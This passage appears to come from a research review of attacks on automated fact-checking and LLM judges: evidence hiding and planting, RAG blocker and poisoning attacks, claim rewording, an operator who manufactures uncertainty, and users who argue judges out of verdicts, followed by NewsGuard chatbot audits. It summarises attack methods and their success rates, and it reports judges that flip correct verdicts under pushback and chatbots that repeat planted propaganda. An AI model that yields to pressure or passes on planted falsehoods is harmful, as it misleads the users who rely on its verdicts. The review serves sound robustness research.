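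Hiding evidence led mainly to abstention, while planting evidence rarely did. The abstention rate also stayed below 12% for less refined versions of the planting attacks. Abdelnabi and Fritz tuned the near-synonym swaps to turn "supported" into "refuted" and vice versa, but about three quarters of the changed verdicts became NEI. A failed attempt to force a wrong verdict can therefore end in abstention.

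Removing the evidence against a claim moves a judge back towards even odds on the log-odds scale, and only evidence for the claim can move it further towards "true". One claim said that the record producer Murda Beatz's real name was Marshall Mathers, and the sentence that refuted it gave his name as Shane Lee Lindstrom. The paraphrase of that sentence kept only that Murda Beatz is a hip hop producer from Fort Erie, Ontario. This is true, so an editor looking for false statements would find nothing to correct, but it is no longer relevant to the claim.

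The search still returned 54% of the paraphrased sentences, so the judge often had the right sentence without the fact needed to check the claim. With the strongest character changes, the search returned only about 17% of the altered sentences, so most of them never reached the judge.

Substituting generated sentences cut the number of correct verdicts by two thirds for supported claims and by one third for refuted ones. The attack would therefore have been more effective at preventing an accurate report from being confirmed than at helping a false post escape a warning.

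The attacker needs to be able to edit the original source. When Abdelnabi and Fritz added the altered sentences but left the originals in place, the judge got 88% to 89% of supported claims right, almost the same as with no attack. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, at least until another editor reverts the change, but few people can edit a newspaper's archive. Evidence is also easy to hide in FEVER because a claim often rests on a single sentence. Invisible changes to one sentence per claim cut accuracy on supported and refuted claims from about 80% to 54%, and changes to five cut it to 45%. A fact reported independently in many places would be much harder to hide.

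A stronger classifier helped against some of these attacks. After a moderate version of the invisible character changes, the largest classifier in the study still judged 65% of supported claims correctly, compared with 40% for the smaller one. Part of that difference arose because the attackers had tuned the changes to the smaller model's vocabulary. Substituting generated sentences worked about equally well against both (32% and 30%), because it removed the facts needed to judge the claims.

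Language-model judges probably react similarly, though the evidence is indirect. The judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested usually abstained on passages written for other claims, but the judge in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* usually gave a decisive verdict on related text. An attacker who hides the deciding sentence today might therefore get an abstention if the remaining passages are off topic, and a confident guess if they are related.

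### When "not enough information" is the right answer

Abdelnabi and Fritz counted every such abstention as an error because the reference label was still "supported" or "refuted". Qiu and colleagues hold that a label belongs to a claim together with its evidence. By that standard, many of these judges answered correctly given the evidence they received. Either way, the reader doesn't learn whether the claim is supported or refuted. But if the judge answered correctly, retraining it to abstain less often would fix the wrong component.

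Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) adopted the second standard in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. According to Liu and colleagues, Atanasova's team removed sentences or optional phrases from the annotated evidence and tested whether three classifiers could detect that the remaining evidence was insufficient. The classifiers were best at detecting missing dates and worst at detecting missing adverbial phrases. NEI was the desired answer here, so the classifiers failed when they gave a true-or-false verdict instead.

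Extra training on altered examples improved the classifiers' ability to recognize insufficient evidence by up to 16.8 points of macro-F1. This helps when evidence is missing by accident, but it probably also makes it easier for an attacker to force an "uncertain" verdict by removing phrases from the evidence, because the classifier is more likely to detect that they are missing.

Both failures appear in a smaller test by Abdelnabi and Fritz, who deleted the annotated evidence for 150 true claims. The share judged "supported" fell from 91.3% to 42.0%, and 86.4% of the changed verdicts became NEI. That works out to about 43% of all the claims moving to NEI and 7% to "refuted". The 42% still judged "supported" may have had other support in the text, or the judge may have responded only to a resemblance between claim and passage.

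### Planted evidence and flips that fall short

Planting evidence can remove uncertain verdicts instead of creating them. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used a text generator to write articles around a claim and added them to the evidence store. Abdelnabi and Fritz quote results for the same judge, whose accuracy on refuted claims fell to 42.4%, about as low as under Abdelnabi and Fritz's own planting attacks. On claims whose correct label was NEI, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 19.5% with the smallest addition and to 15.5% with ten added paragraphs. The generator had copied the claim in about a fifth of cases, which may make the attack look stronger than it would be against a careful reader.

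Planted evidence was less effective against true claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims for the same 150 true claims, generated evidence for them, and added it after deleting the original evidence. After this, 52.6% of the claims were judged "supported", more than after deletion alone. Some of the generated sentences had accidentally supported the original claim, and others did not contradict it. Only 38.4% of the changed verdicts became NEI, or roughly 15% of all the claims, compared with 24% that became "refuted". Adding the generated evidence had changed the most common failure from abstention to a wrong verdict.

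When the original evidence stayed in place, the judge often kept its verdict even though the planted sentences outnumbered the genuine ones. For example, one true claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, and three planted sentences named Columbia Pictures instead. The judge still answered "supported", but its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

That attack failed under the classifier's rule of returning the most likely label. But the planted sentences shifted the log-odds by about 1.4, which was enough to lower the classifier's confidence below 0.90, so a system that required that much confidence would have abstained. This is only one example, but it shows how an experiment that records only final verdicts can miss attacks that would succeed against a more cautious system.

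An attacker can also exploit a label for conflicting evidence. Under the simple rule in the AVeriTeC baseline, one supporting and one refuting passage are enough for a verdict of "conflicting evidence". An attacker can therefore cause an uncertain verdict without hiding any evidence, by getting one contrary passage into the packet and getting the system to classify it as contrary. This follows from the rule and is not an experimental result.

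Later attacks target more elaborate systems. Liu and colleagues describe Fact2Fiction, a 2025 attack on fact-checkers that divide a claim into parts and search for evidence on each. The attacker uses the system's explanations for its verdicts to decide what false evidence to write. The attack succeeded against two such systems, but success alone does not show how often they abstained. Liu and colleagues counted 13 attacks on evidence and found defences against only two of them. One of those defences was the omission test.

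### Blocking an answer with one document

In the FEVER experiments, hiding evidence required editing the original source. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding a single document can also suppress an answer, though it studied question answering rather than fact-checking. The system searched a large collection, gave five documents to a language model and asked it to answer from them. The attacker could add one "blocker" document, submit questions to the system and revise the document after seeing the replies. The attacker knew the exact wording of the target question but not which language model the system used.

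Shafran and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of two datasets and counted only those that the system had answered before the attack. Across six open models and several set-ups, the attack stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of these questions. Blockers designed to make the system reply that the documents held too little information succeeded on 31% to 69%, with an average of 50% over the 24 combinations of model, dataset and search method. They found that the lost answers were due to the blocker's content, not to the absence of the genuine document it had displaced.

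Shafran and colleagues designed other blockers to make the model reply that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. In a fact-checker, these replies would count as refusals, not abstentions. Models with higher scores on a general safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, which Shafran and colleagues attribute partly to these models' readiness to decline questions that seem unsafe.

The rates overstate the number of correct answers lost, because a question counted as answered even if the original answer was wrong. Blockers made for one of the six models seldom worked on another, with success rates of 0% to 19%. Tests aimed directly at larger models used only ten questions each. The attack blocked one answer from GPT-4o and three each from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

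Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested attacks meant to cause abstention and attacks meant to cause a wrong answer, so their results can be used to compare how easy each is to cause. The target was GPT-4o-mini, which answered from five retrieved passages. They then repeated the tests after adding more passages with the correct answer to the collections. Of their test questions, the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ dataset are the closest to true-or-false claims. The table compares three attacks that aimed for a refusal with CRAG-AK, the wrong-answer attack that held up best in the enlarged collections.

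| Collection searched for BoolQ questions | Three refusal attacks succeeded | CRAG-AK produced the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51–80% | 91% |
| More correct passages | 0–3% | 48% |
| Many more correct passages | 0–2% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of 100 target questions for each type of attack, so small differences between attacks mean little. The large differences contradict a simple reading of the log-odds example, in which causing an abstention always takes less evidence than causing a wrong verdict. That example assumed a system that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and GPT-4o-mini had no such threshold here. A passage suggesting that nobody knows the answer has little effect when several other passages give the answer, while a passage with a different answer competes with them directly.

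Defences also worked better against refusal attacks than against attacks aiming for a specific wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of ordinary search queries, two methods that change how the model uses retrieved passages, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, cut the success rate of refusal attacks from between 59% and 87% to at most 8%. Wrong-answer attacks still succeeded 33% to 69% of the time. Shafran's high rates therefore probably apply best to questions with few good sources. For a fact-checker, these would include fresh rumours and local events, where "not enough information" is also least likely to arouse suspicion.

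### Wording that makes a false claim sound uncertain

An attacker who controls neither the evidence nor the system can still choose how the claim is worded. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, took 211 false claims from ClimateFEVER and kept those that a language model had correctly judged false. They reworded each claim in six ways that express uncertainty, such as adding "may", turning it into a question or opening with a phrase like "it is believed". The same model then judged the new versions without being given any evidence.

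| Model | Restated claims | No longer called false | No longer called false when stated as a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,086 | 271 (25%) | 44% |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion parameters | 816 | 194 (24%) | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v2, 16 billion parameters | 660 | 183 (28%) | 50% |

(The last column follows from the paper's counts, after correcting one for LLaMA 3 that does not match the paper's own total.)

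It is unknown how many of these verdicts became "uncertain". The prompt offered only true and false, and van de Sande and colleagues put every reply other than "false" into one category, whether the model answered "true", repeated the question or wrote something else. The 25% therefore includes every change from "false" to another reply and does not measure abstention. A platform that warns only about false posts would lose the warning in all these cases.

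Some of the new verdicts may also have been correct. The researchers give the example of "some people believe the earth is flat," which is true because it is about people's beliefs, not the shape of the earth. This probably explains part of the higher rate for claims stated as beliefs. The researchers take no position on the right verdict for a restated claim, partly because a system that treats every hedged statement as misinformation would flag people who are only discussing a claim.

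The reworded claims were compared with the originals, not with neutral paraphrases that kept the same degree of certainty. Every original had already received the verdict "false", so any change could only lower the share of "false" verdicts. Some of the effect may come from the rewording itself. A useful follow-up would include neutral paraphrases, offer "uncertain" as a third answer, and count each verdict separately.

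Rewording a claim can also make the evidence harder to find. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers rewrote FEVER claims in a conversational style. One search tool's success at finding the right documents fell from 90% to 72.2%, although the evidence was still in the collection. This drop doesn't show how many verdicts became uncertain, because whether the judge abstained would depend on what it received instead.

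### An operator who manufactures doubt

A dishonest operator can attack a system without tampering with claims or evidence, by lowering the model's confidence for chosen people. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack on image and tabular data in *Confidential Guardian* and tested the calibration check against it.

The operator starts with an ordinary, well-calibrated model and trains it further. For most inputs, the training rewards confident correct answers. For inputs in the chosen group, it pushes the probabilities towards an almost even split that still slightly favours the correct answer. With *C* possible answers, the correct one has a target probability of *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*, and each of the others has (1 − *ε*)/*C*. The operator chooses *ε*, the difference between these two probabilities.

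For a true-or-false judge with *ε* at 0.10, the correct verdict would have a target probability of 0.55. If forced to choose, the judge would still pick the correct verdict, but a service with a threshold of 0.90 would answer "uncertain".

An auditor checks calibration by sorting predictions into bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band, is the expected calibration error. If a model reports 55% confidence on a group of claims but gets 95% of them right, its reported uncertainty is artificial.

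| Data and targeted group | Group's share of the data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the targeted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images: willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace portraits: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loans: under-35s with low credit scores, borrowing for home improvement | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
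| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the calibration error rose two- to threefold. The gap between accuracy and confidence was much smaller for the loan and income data, which have only two possible answers. In the loan data, the model was right on 94% of the targeted group at an intended confidence of 60%, so the gap would have been about 0.34 if the confidence band had contained only that group. The measured gap was 0.11, probably because the band also included applicants for whom the model's low confidence was genuine. An operator could hide the same manipulation in a true-or-false fact-checker, since a confidence near 0.55 is normal for a difficult claim.

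These results show how far the manipulated band stands out, but not how often an auditor would catch a dishonest operator or wrongly suspect an honest one. Poor calibration also has innocent causes, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The auditor's reference set must also include examples from the targeted group. The manipulation became harder to detect as the researchers removed more of those examples. An auditor who tests a fact-checker on general knowledge could miss a model that loses confidence only on claims about one politician.

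For the loan and income models, it took less than a second per example to prove cryptographically that the scores came from the operator's actual model. The researchers estimated 333 seconds per example for the portrait model, so checking 1,000 examples one after another would take almost four days. A large language model would require far more computation. The check also needs a numerical confidence score, and a system like Yang's does not use one when the language model chooses "uncertain" directly. An auditor could instead force such a system to give verdicts on the claims it marked "uncertain" and look for a topic on which those verdicts are nearly always right.

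### Where abstention was measured

Hiding or deleting evidence is the only one of these attacks for which verdict counts from a fact-checking system show abstention as the most common failure. Those counts come from small classifiers on FEVER, so applying them to today's language-model judges is an inference. Planted evidence mostly led to wrong verdicts. Shafran and colleagues measured non-answers directly in question answering, but they designed their attack to produce them. Their results show that an attacker can force an abstention, not that attacks in general tend to end in one.

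Hedged claims might lead the system to abstain, but this is only a guess because "uncertain" was not among the permitted answers. The dishonest operator deliberately lowers the system's confidence and also sets the threshold, which affects how many people the system turns away.

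## Attacks that end in a wrong true-or-false verdict

Hiding the evidence for a claim often makes a fact-checker abstain. Forcing a true-or-false verdict prevents this, but it makes the system robust only if the verdict is correct. In tests of forced-choice systems, the verdict is often wrong, even when the attacker can only reword the claim.

### Rewording the claim

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checkers that search the web and use a language model to judge claims. The attacker could choose the wording of a claim and read the system's output, but could not change the evidence or see inside the system. A language model revised each claim for up to ten rounds, testing the revisions on a stand-in system (a version of GPT-4o with web search). The researchers then gave the finished claims to the three targets.

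They used 1,642 real-world claims from a dataset called MOCHEG, split almost evenly between two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | After the worst spelling or character attack | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| Stand-in system | 90.5% | – | 57.4% |

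Two of the three targets ended up barely better than random guessing. LEMMA's precision and recall imply that it gave the same answer to about 78% of the reworded claims, although that answer was right for only half of them.

An attack counted as successful only if the new wording kept the claim's factual content. Software checked this by comparing the two versions, and people reviewed cases that passed only a relaxed form of the check. On the stand-in system, 42.1% of verdicts flipped but only 36.6% counted as successes, so about one flip in eight failed the check. Some of the rewordings that passed made the claim conditional or speculative, which can change the correct verdict, as van de Sande and colleagues' hedged claims showed.

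Ou and colleagues note that the stand-in system often found a published fact-check of the original claim, including its verdict. Part of the damage may therefore come from changed wording that keeps the search from finding that article. Abstaining would be reasonable when a judge loses its best source, but these systems were supposed to choose true or false anyway.

### What the two-way design hides

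Ou and colleagues removed MOCHEG's NEI claims because their threat model allows only two verdicts. This is understandable, since a forced-choice system can't get such claims right. But as the log-odds example showed, these are also the claims on which a forced-choice system is most vulnerable to an attacker.

Removing the NEI claims also makes DEFAME look more accurate and the attack look more damaging. If a third of the test claims had been NEI, as in FEVER, DEFAME's accuracy could have been at most about 52% before the attack and 36% after it, and the apparent effect of the attack would have shrunk from 25 points to 17.

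The researchers also did not report HiSS's accuracy under a spelling attack that replaces letters with digits and symbols, because HiSS refused to answer so often. They argue that this case has little practical relevance because people would struggle to read such text too, which is a fair reason to discount the attack. But the refusals show that removing "uncertain" from the list of verdicts does not stop a language model from declining in its own words. If a platform treats a refusal as no verdict, its forced-choice system effectively has an "uncertain" option, and an attacker can try to trigger it.

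Ou and colleagues don't report how often the systems refused under the main attack, or how they scored any refusals. If they counted refusals as errors, some of DEFAME's 25-point loss comes from missing verdicts rather than wrong ones.

### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) gave the judges the annotated evidence, so search failures cannot explain their results. They trained three judges to answer true or false: a small text classifier and two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They again excluded NEI claims. Another language model then rewrote each test claim in 15 persuasive styles. The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, a similar dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables.

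An attacker who picked a style at random lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on FEVER and 16.8 on FEVEROUS. Typos, synonyms, neutral paraphrases and other ordinary rewordings lowered it by at most 10 points on FEVER. An attacker who could query the judge and choose the most damaging of the 15 versions reduced its accuracy on FEVER to between 12.7% and 16.4%.

The last result is less alarming than it looks, because the judge gets credit for a claim only if it withstands all 15 versions, which is much harder than answering once. Some versions may also have had no correct true-or-false answer. Annotators checked 30 rewrites in each style, and the researchers kept the styles in which more than 80% of the rewrites preserved the original label. Fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites in those styles had switched between true and false, so a sizeable share could have become neither, presumably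 because they were too vague to check. Leite and colleagues found that the most damaging styles remove concrete information and add ambiguity.

If one version in ten had lost its label in this way, independently of the others, about 79% of claims would have at least one such version among their 15, and an attacker looking for the worst version would tend to find it. The right verdict on that version would be "uncertain", which these judges could not give. The random attacker's results are less vulnerable to this problem, and they are enough to show that judges forced to choose between true and false can still be wrong when given perfect evidence.

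### Planted evidence and a four-way verdict

A system with an uncertain option can also give the opposite of the right verdict. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers on the Fact2Fiction attack mentioned earlier to count such reversals separately from abstentions.

The attacker could submit a claim to the fact-checker, read its verdict and explanation, and then add false passages to the evidence store. The targets were DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions, and a simpler system that searches for the whole claim. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and AVeriTeC's four labels. For each system, He and colleagues tested only claims it had correctly labeled supported or refuted before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

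The attack success rate counts only exact reversals, from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, while the system fail rate counts every wrong verdict. The correct answer for every claim in the test was either "supported" or "refuted", so the difference between the two rates is the share of claims that ended as "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

| System and attack | False passages, relative to genuine ones | Reversed | Became uncertain | Uncertain share of all failures |
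|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, simplest attack | 1% | 17.8% | 17.1% | 49% |
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG (an earlier attack) | 1% | 33.5% | 14.1% | 30% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 1% | 42.4% | 13.4% | 24% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 8% | 63.6% | 11.1% | 15% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 1% | 46.0% | 19.3% | 30% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 8% | 59.9% | 17.1% | 22% |

(The last two columns follow by subtraction and division from the paper's rates.)

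At the 1% level, the attacker added about eight passages per claim and reversed more than 40% of verdicts, even though two uncertain labels were available. As in the log-odds example, abstentions made up a smaller share of the failures when the attack was stronger. On DEFAME, they fell from about half of the failures under the simplest attack to 15% under the strongest.

Some of these failures might have happened without an attack. The researchers selected claims that the system got right in one run, and ran the language models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs. Repeating the test on untouched evidence would show how many verdicts change anyway.

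He et al. made the uncertain option more useful with a defence that filtered out retrieved passages that were suspiciously similar to one another. With 1% false passages, the filter cut DEFAME's reversals from 42.4% to 26.0%, but uncertain verdicts rose from 13.4% to 21.2%, offsetting nearly half of the reduction. On InFact, reversals fell from 46.0% to 26.6% while uncertain verdicts rose only from 19.3% to 20.9%, so most of the reduction became correct verdicts. The filter would look about equally helpful on both systems if only reversals were counted.

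When Fact2Fiction did not use InFact's explanation to decide where to concentrate its false passages, its success rate at the 1% level fell from 46.0% to 33.6%.

A reader can't count on such an explanation to expose a reversed verdict. *ADMIT* (2025), another study of planted evidence, found that every successful reversal came with an explanation that supported the wrong verdict and showed no sign of manipulation. This was true of every model and dataset tested, including models trained to reason at length.

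### Arguing with the judge afterwards

All these attacks happen before the verdict. A chatbot user, or someone appealing an automated moderation decision, can also dispute the verdict afterwards. Three recent studies measured what happens after such a challenge, but none used fact-checking tasks, so their rates may not apply here.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine commercial language models on 14 tasks. The models judged whether a chatbot's answer was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether a person or an AI had written it, and whether a reply to a political prompt hedged or refused. Without pressure, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated or trivially changed the request. After ten turns of fixed pushback, 25% to 71% changed. When another language model tailored its arguments to the judging model's replies, 62% to 91% changed.

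Both ranges match averages over the nine models on different tasks. The first matches results on the two-way tasks under the strongest fixed challenge, in which the judge was falsely told that three independent reviewers had all disagreed with it. On the same tasks, repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" changed only 12% to 41% of verdicts. In the second range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. Averaged over the tasks, about half of the verdicts had changed after ten turns with a persuader.

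The researchers had also deliberately chosen borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the various kinds of fixed pushback changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The persuading models changed about 70% of verdicts in both sets.

Most verdict changes were away from the correct label, 56% to 63% of them under fixed pushback and 70% with a persuader. The paper concludes that pressure corrupts verdicts, but this evidence alone doesn't show that pressure is especially effective against correct ones. If a judge is initially right on 60% of items with two possible labels and changes its verdicts at random, 60% of its changes will also be away from the correct label. On these figures, though, giving in to pushback is a poor way to correct errors.

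*Jagged Judges* comes close to testing the effect of the available verdicts, because it subjected the same models to the same kinds of pressure on a two-way scale and on a scale from 1 to 5. Under most kinds of pressure, two-way verdicts changed 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as five-point verdicts after one challenge, and 1.1 to 2.4 times as often after ten. But a five-point verdict had to move at least two places to count as changed. A move from 4 to the midpoint of 3 therefore counted as no change, although it would satisfy someone trying to escape a clear verdict. The midpoint also doesn't mean "uncertain". On the safety scale, for instance, it means "moderately unsafe".

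In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged each answer once. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

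When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected six wrong ones, so its number of correct answers fell from 133 to 67. The question barely affected the other three models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell sharply when it was told that it was wrong. A test with only one kind of challenge would have missed one of these failures. The researchers marked each second answer only as correct or incorrect, so a reply that withdrew the first answer without offering another would have counted as incorrect. GPT-5.2's drop may therefore include some abstentions.

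The third study, *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), used a true forced choice, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decided which of two chatbot responses was better. Repeating the request changed 2 of 200 decisions, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges that argued for the rejected response reversed 49% of decisions, or 74% when they cited expert opinion. A model that gives consistent decisions in repeated tests can therefore still reverse them when challenged.

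In a second test, the challenge favoured one response regardless of which the judge had chosen. This reversed 19.4% of decisions but did not shift them towards the favoured response overall. If neutral reconsideration again changed nothing, about 9% of decisions must have switched towards that response and 11% away from it. Some judges were evidently reacting to being challenged rather than to the argument. When only two verdicts are allowed, an attacker who already knows the judge's answer can exploit this, because any reversal produces the other verdict. With a third option, the judge might stop at "uncertain".

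### The missing comparison

None of these studies ran the same attack on the same system with and without an uncertain option, so they can't show which verdict set fails less. Ou and colleagues tested DEFAME with two verdicts and He and colleagues tested it with four, but the attacks, claims and scoring all differed. The theoretical guarantees for classifiers that may reject an input don't answer the question either, because a system can satisfy them by rejecting everything an attacker has tampered with.

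Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested one attack on datasets with different numbers of labels. The F1 score fell by 1% to 15% of its original value on a dataset with three labels and by 12% to 47% on one with six. False sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence collection for the three-label dataset and 7.4% for the six-label one, so the larger loss may not come from the extra labels. When false sentences filled about 17% of the retrieved evidence, the loss was 12% with three labels and 12% or 24% with six, depending on the search model. Each result comes from a single training run. The extra labels include grades such as "barely true", which are not uncertain verdicts, and the researchers contaminated only the evidence used to train the judge, not the evidence it was given during the test.

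The results of He and colleagues set limits on what a direct comparison could find. With 1% false passages, DEFAME reversed 42.4% of its verdicts and changed another 13.4% to uncertain. If it had lacked the uncertain options and its other verdicts had stayed the same, it would have been wrong on between 42.4% and 55.8% of the claims, depending on its verdicts on that 13.4%.

Let *q* be the share of those in-between claims that it would have got wrong, and let *c* again be the harm of an abstention relative to an error. The loss per claim is 0.424 + 0.134*c* with the uncertain options and 0.424 + 0.134*q* without them, so the options help under attack if *c* is smaller than *q*. Nobody has measured *q* for this attack. In the logic experiment by Ling and colleagues, which had no attacker, *q* was about 0.34. It is probably higher when the judge has just read false evidence, but that is a guess.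 If a platform only puts warnings on false claims, an abstention on a false claim is as bad as an error (*c* = 1), so the options cannot help.

The assumption that the other verdicts would stay the same may also be wrong, because adding an option can change how a model chooses between the existing ones. A proper test would therefore need complete runs under both verdict sets:

1. Use the same judge and the same claims, including some whose correct label is "uncertain", and save the evidence packets.
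2. Run every claim with and without the uncertain option, before and after the attack. This gives four sets of verdicts. The two sets from before the attack show what the option costs when nobody is interfering.
3. Repeat each run to measure how many verdicts change by chance.
4. Let the attacker adapt to each verdict set separately, with the same budget. An attack designed to reverse a forced choice may be a poor test of a system that can abstain, and the other way round.
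5. Test each of the attacker's possible goals, such as getting a false claim called true or merely preventing the verdict "false".
6. Report how many verdicts moved from each answer to each other answer, and count refusals separately.

The test would also need more claims than these studies used. DEFAME's 13.4% is only 36 uncertain verdicts. If half of them turned out wrong under a forced choice, the margin of error on *q* would be about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take roughly 385 uncertain verdicts, or about 2,900 attacked claims at the same 13.4% rate.

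## What chatbots and platforms in use do with doubtful claims

Outsiders can't run that comparison on a commercial chatbot, because they can't remove one of its answer options or control which passages it reads. They can only give it claims and classify its replies. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has done this regularly since 2024.

According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard picks ten false claims and writes three prompts for each: a neutral one, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Ten chatbots produce 300 replies. Each reply repeats the falsehood, debunks it or counts as a non-response.

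"Non-response" is a broader category than abstention. It includes replies that cite the end of the chatbot's training data, refusals to discuss a sensitive topic, and presumably refusals to write propaganda in response to a malicious prompt, where declining is arguably right.

### Fewer non-responses, more falsehoods

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how chatbots responded to false claims in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, and repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. Subtracting these rates from 100% shows that debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

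NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" because the chatbots stopped declining to answer when they began searching the web, which contains planted falsehoods. The audits in between don't show a steady tradeoff. *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the results for December 2024. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 falsehoods, 38 non-responses and 198 debunks in June 2025, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July.

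| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Non-response | Debunked it | Falsehoods as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

(The last column, which leaves out non-responses, follows by division.)

Between July and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only five. Even if every lost non-response had become a falsehood, that would account for only a third of the rise. From August to December 2024, falsehoods rose by 22 points and non-responses fell by nine.

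The results for individual chatbots also suggest that false answers did not simply replace non-responses. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Since it had no non-responses in 2024, its false answers must have replaced debunks. Mistral's chatbot repeated 36.67% in both years.

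Much of the change between audits may come from the choice of claims. NewsGuard chooses ten new claims for each audit, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies. Replacing two claims that every chatbot debunks with two that most repeat would be enough to produce the rise from July to August. NewsGuard attributed the high rate in June 2025 to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran.

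Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that the companies had their chatbots answer more prompts and gave them web access in the same year. Web access could increase falsehoods even on questions that a chatbot had always answered. To separate the two effects, a company would have to test the same model on the same claims with search on and off, and with and without the instruction to decline less. An outside auditor doesn't control those settings and may not know when they change.

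There is good evidence that bad sources were part of the problem. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", and six repeated this invented story as fact. The Decoder traces it to the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish material for AI systems to pick up. The planted-evidence attacks in the laboratory were similar, and also led more often to a wrong verdict than to an uncertain one.

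### How much a non-response counts

Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on how harmful a non-response is. If a non-response is again *c* times as harmful as a repeated falsehood, the average loss per reply was 0.18 + 0.31*c* in August 2024 and 0.35 in August 2025. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.55, so users were better off in 2024 if they considered a non-response less than about 55% as bad as a repeated falsehood.

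NewsGuard's summary measure, the fail rate, adds falsehoods and non-responses, which amounts to setting *c* at 1. The chatbots improved by that measure, from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) nevertheless reports in the subtitle of its press release that the "average fail rate" doubled, using the term for falsehoods alone. It explains the broader measure further down. In its description of the *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard treats non-responses as a way of avoiding the problem. The company sells testing services to AI developers.

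Every claim in these audits is false, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. The audits can't show how often a chatbot declines to confirm a true report or calls it false. They also contain no claims for which "nobody knows yet" would be the best answer, although breaking news must produce many of these.

### The 2026 tests

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods in more than 28% of replies in January 2026, down from 35% the previous August. The January figure is based on new claims and a slightly different set of chatbots. Without the non-response rate, it is unclear whether the chatbots gave better answers or went back to declining to answer.

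In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The researchers asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about each narrative. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. This is higher than the 65% found in August 2025, but the 2026 test had no malicious prompts and covered fewer chatbots, so it doesn't establish a trend.

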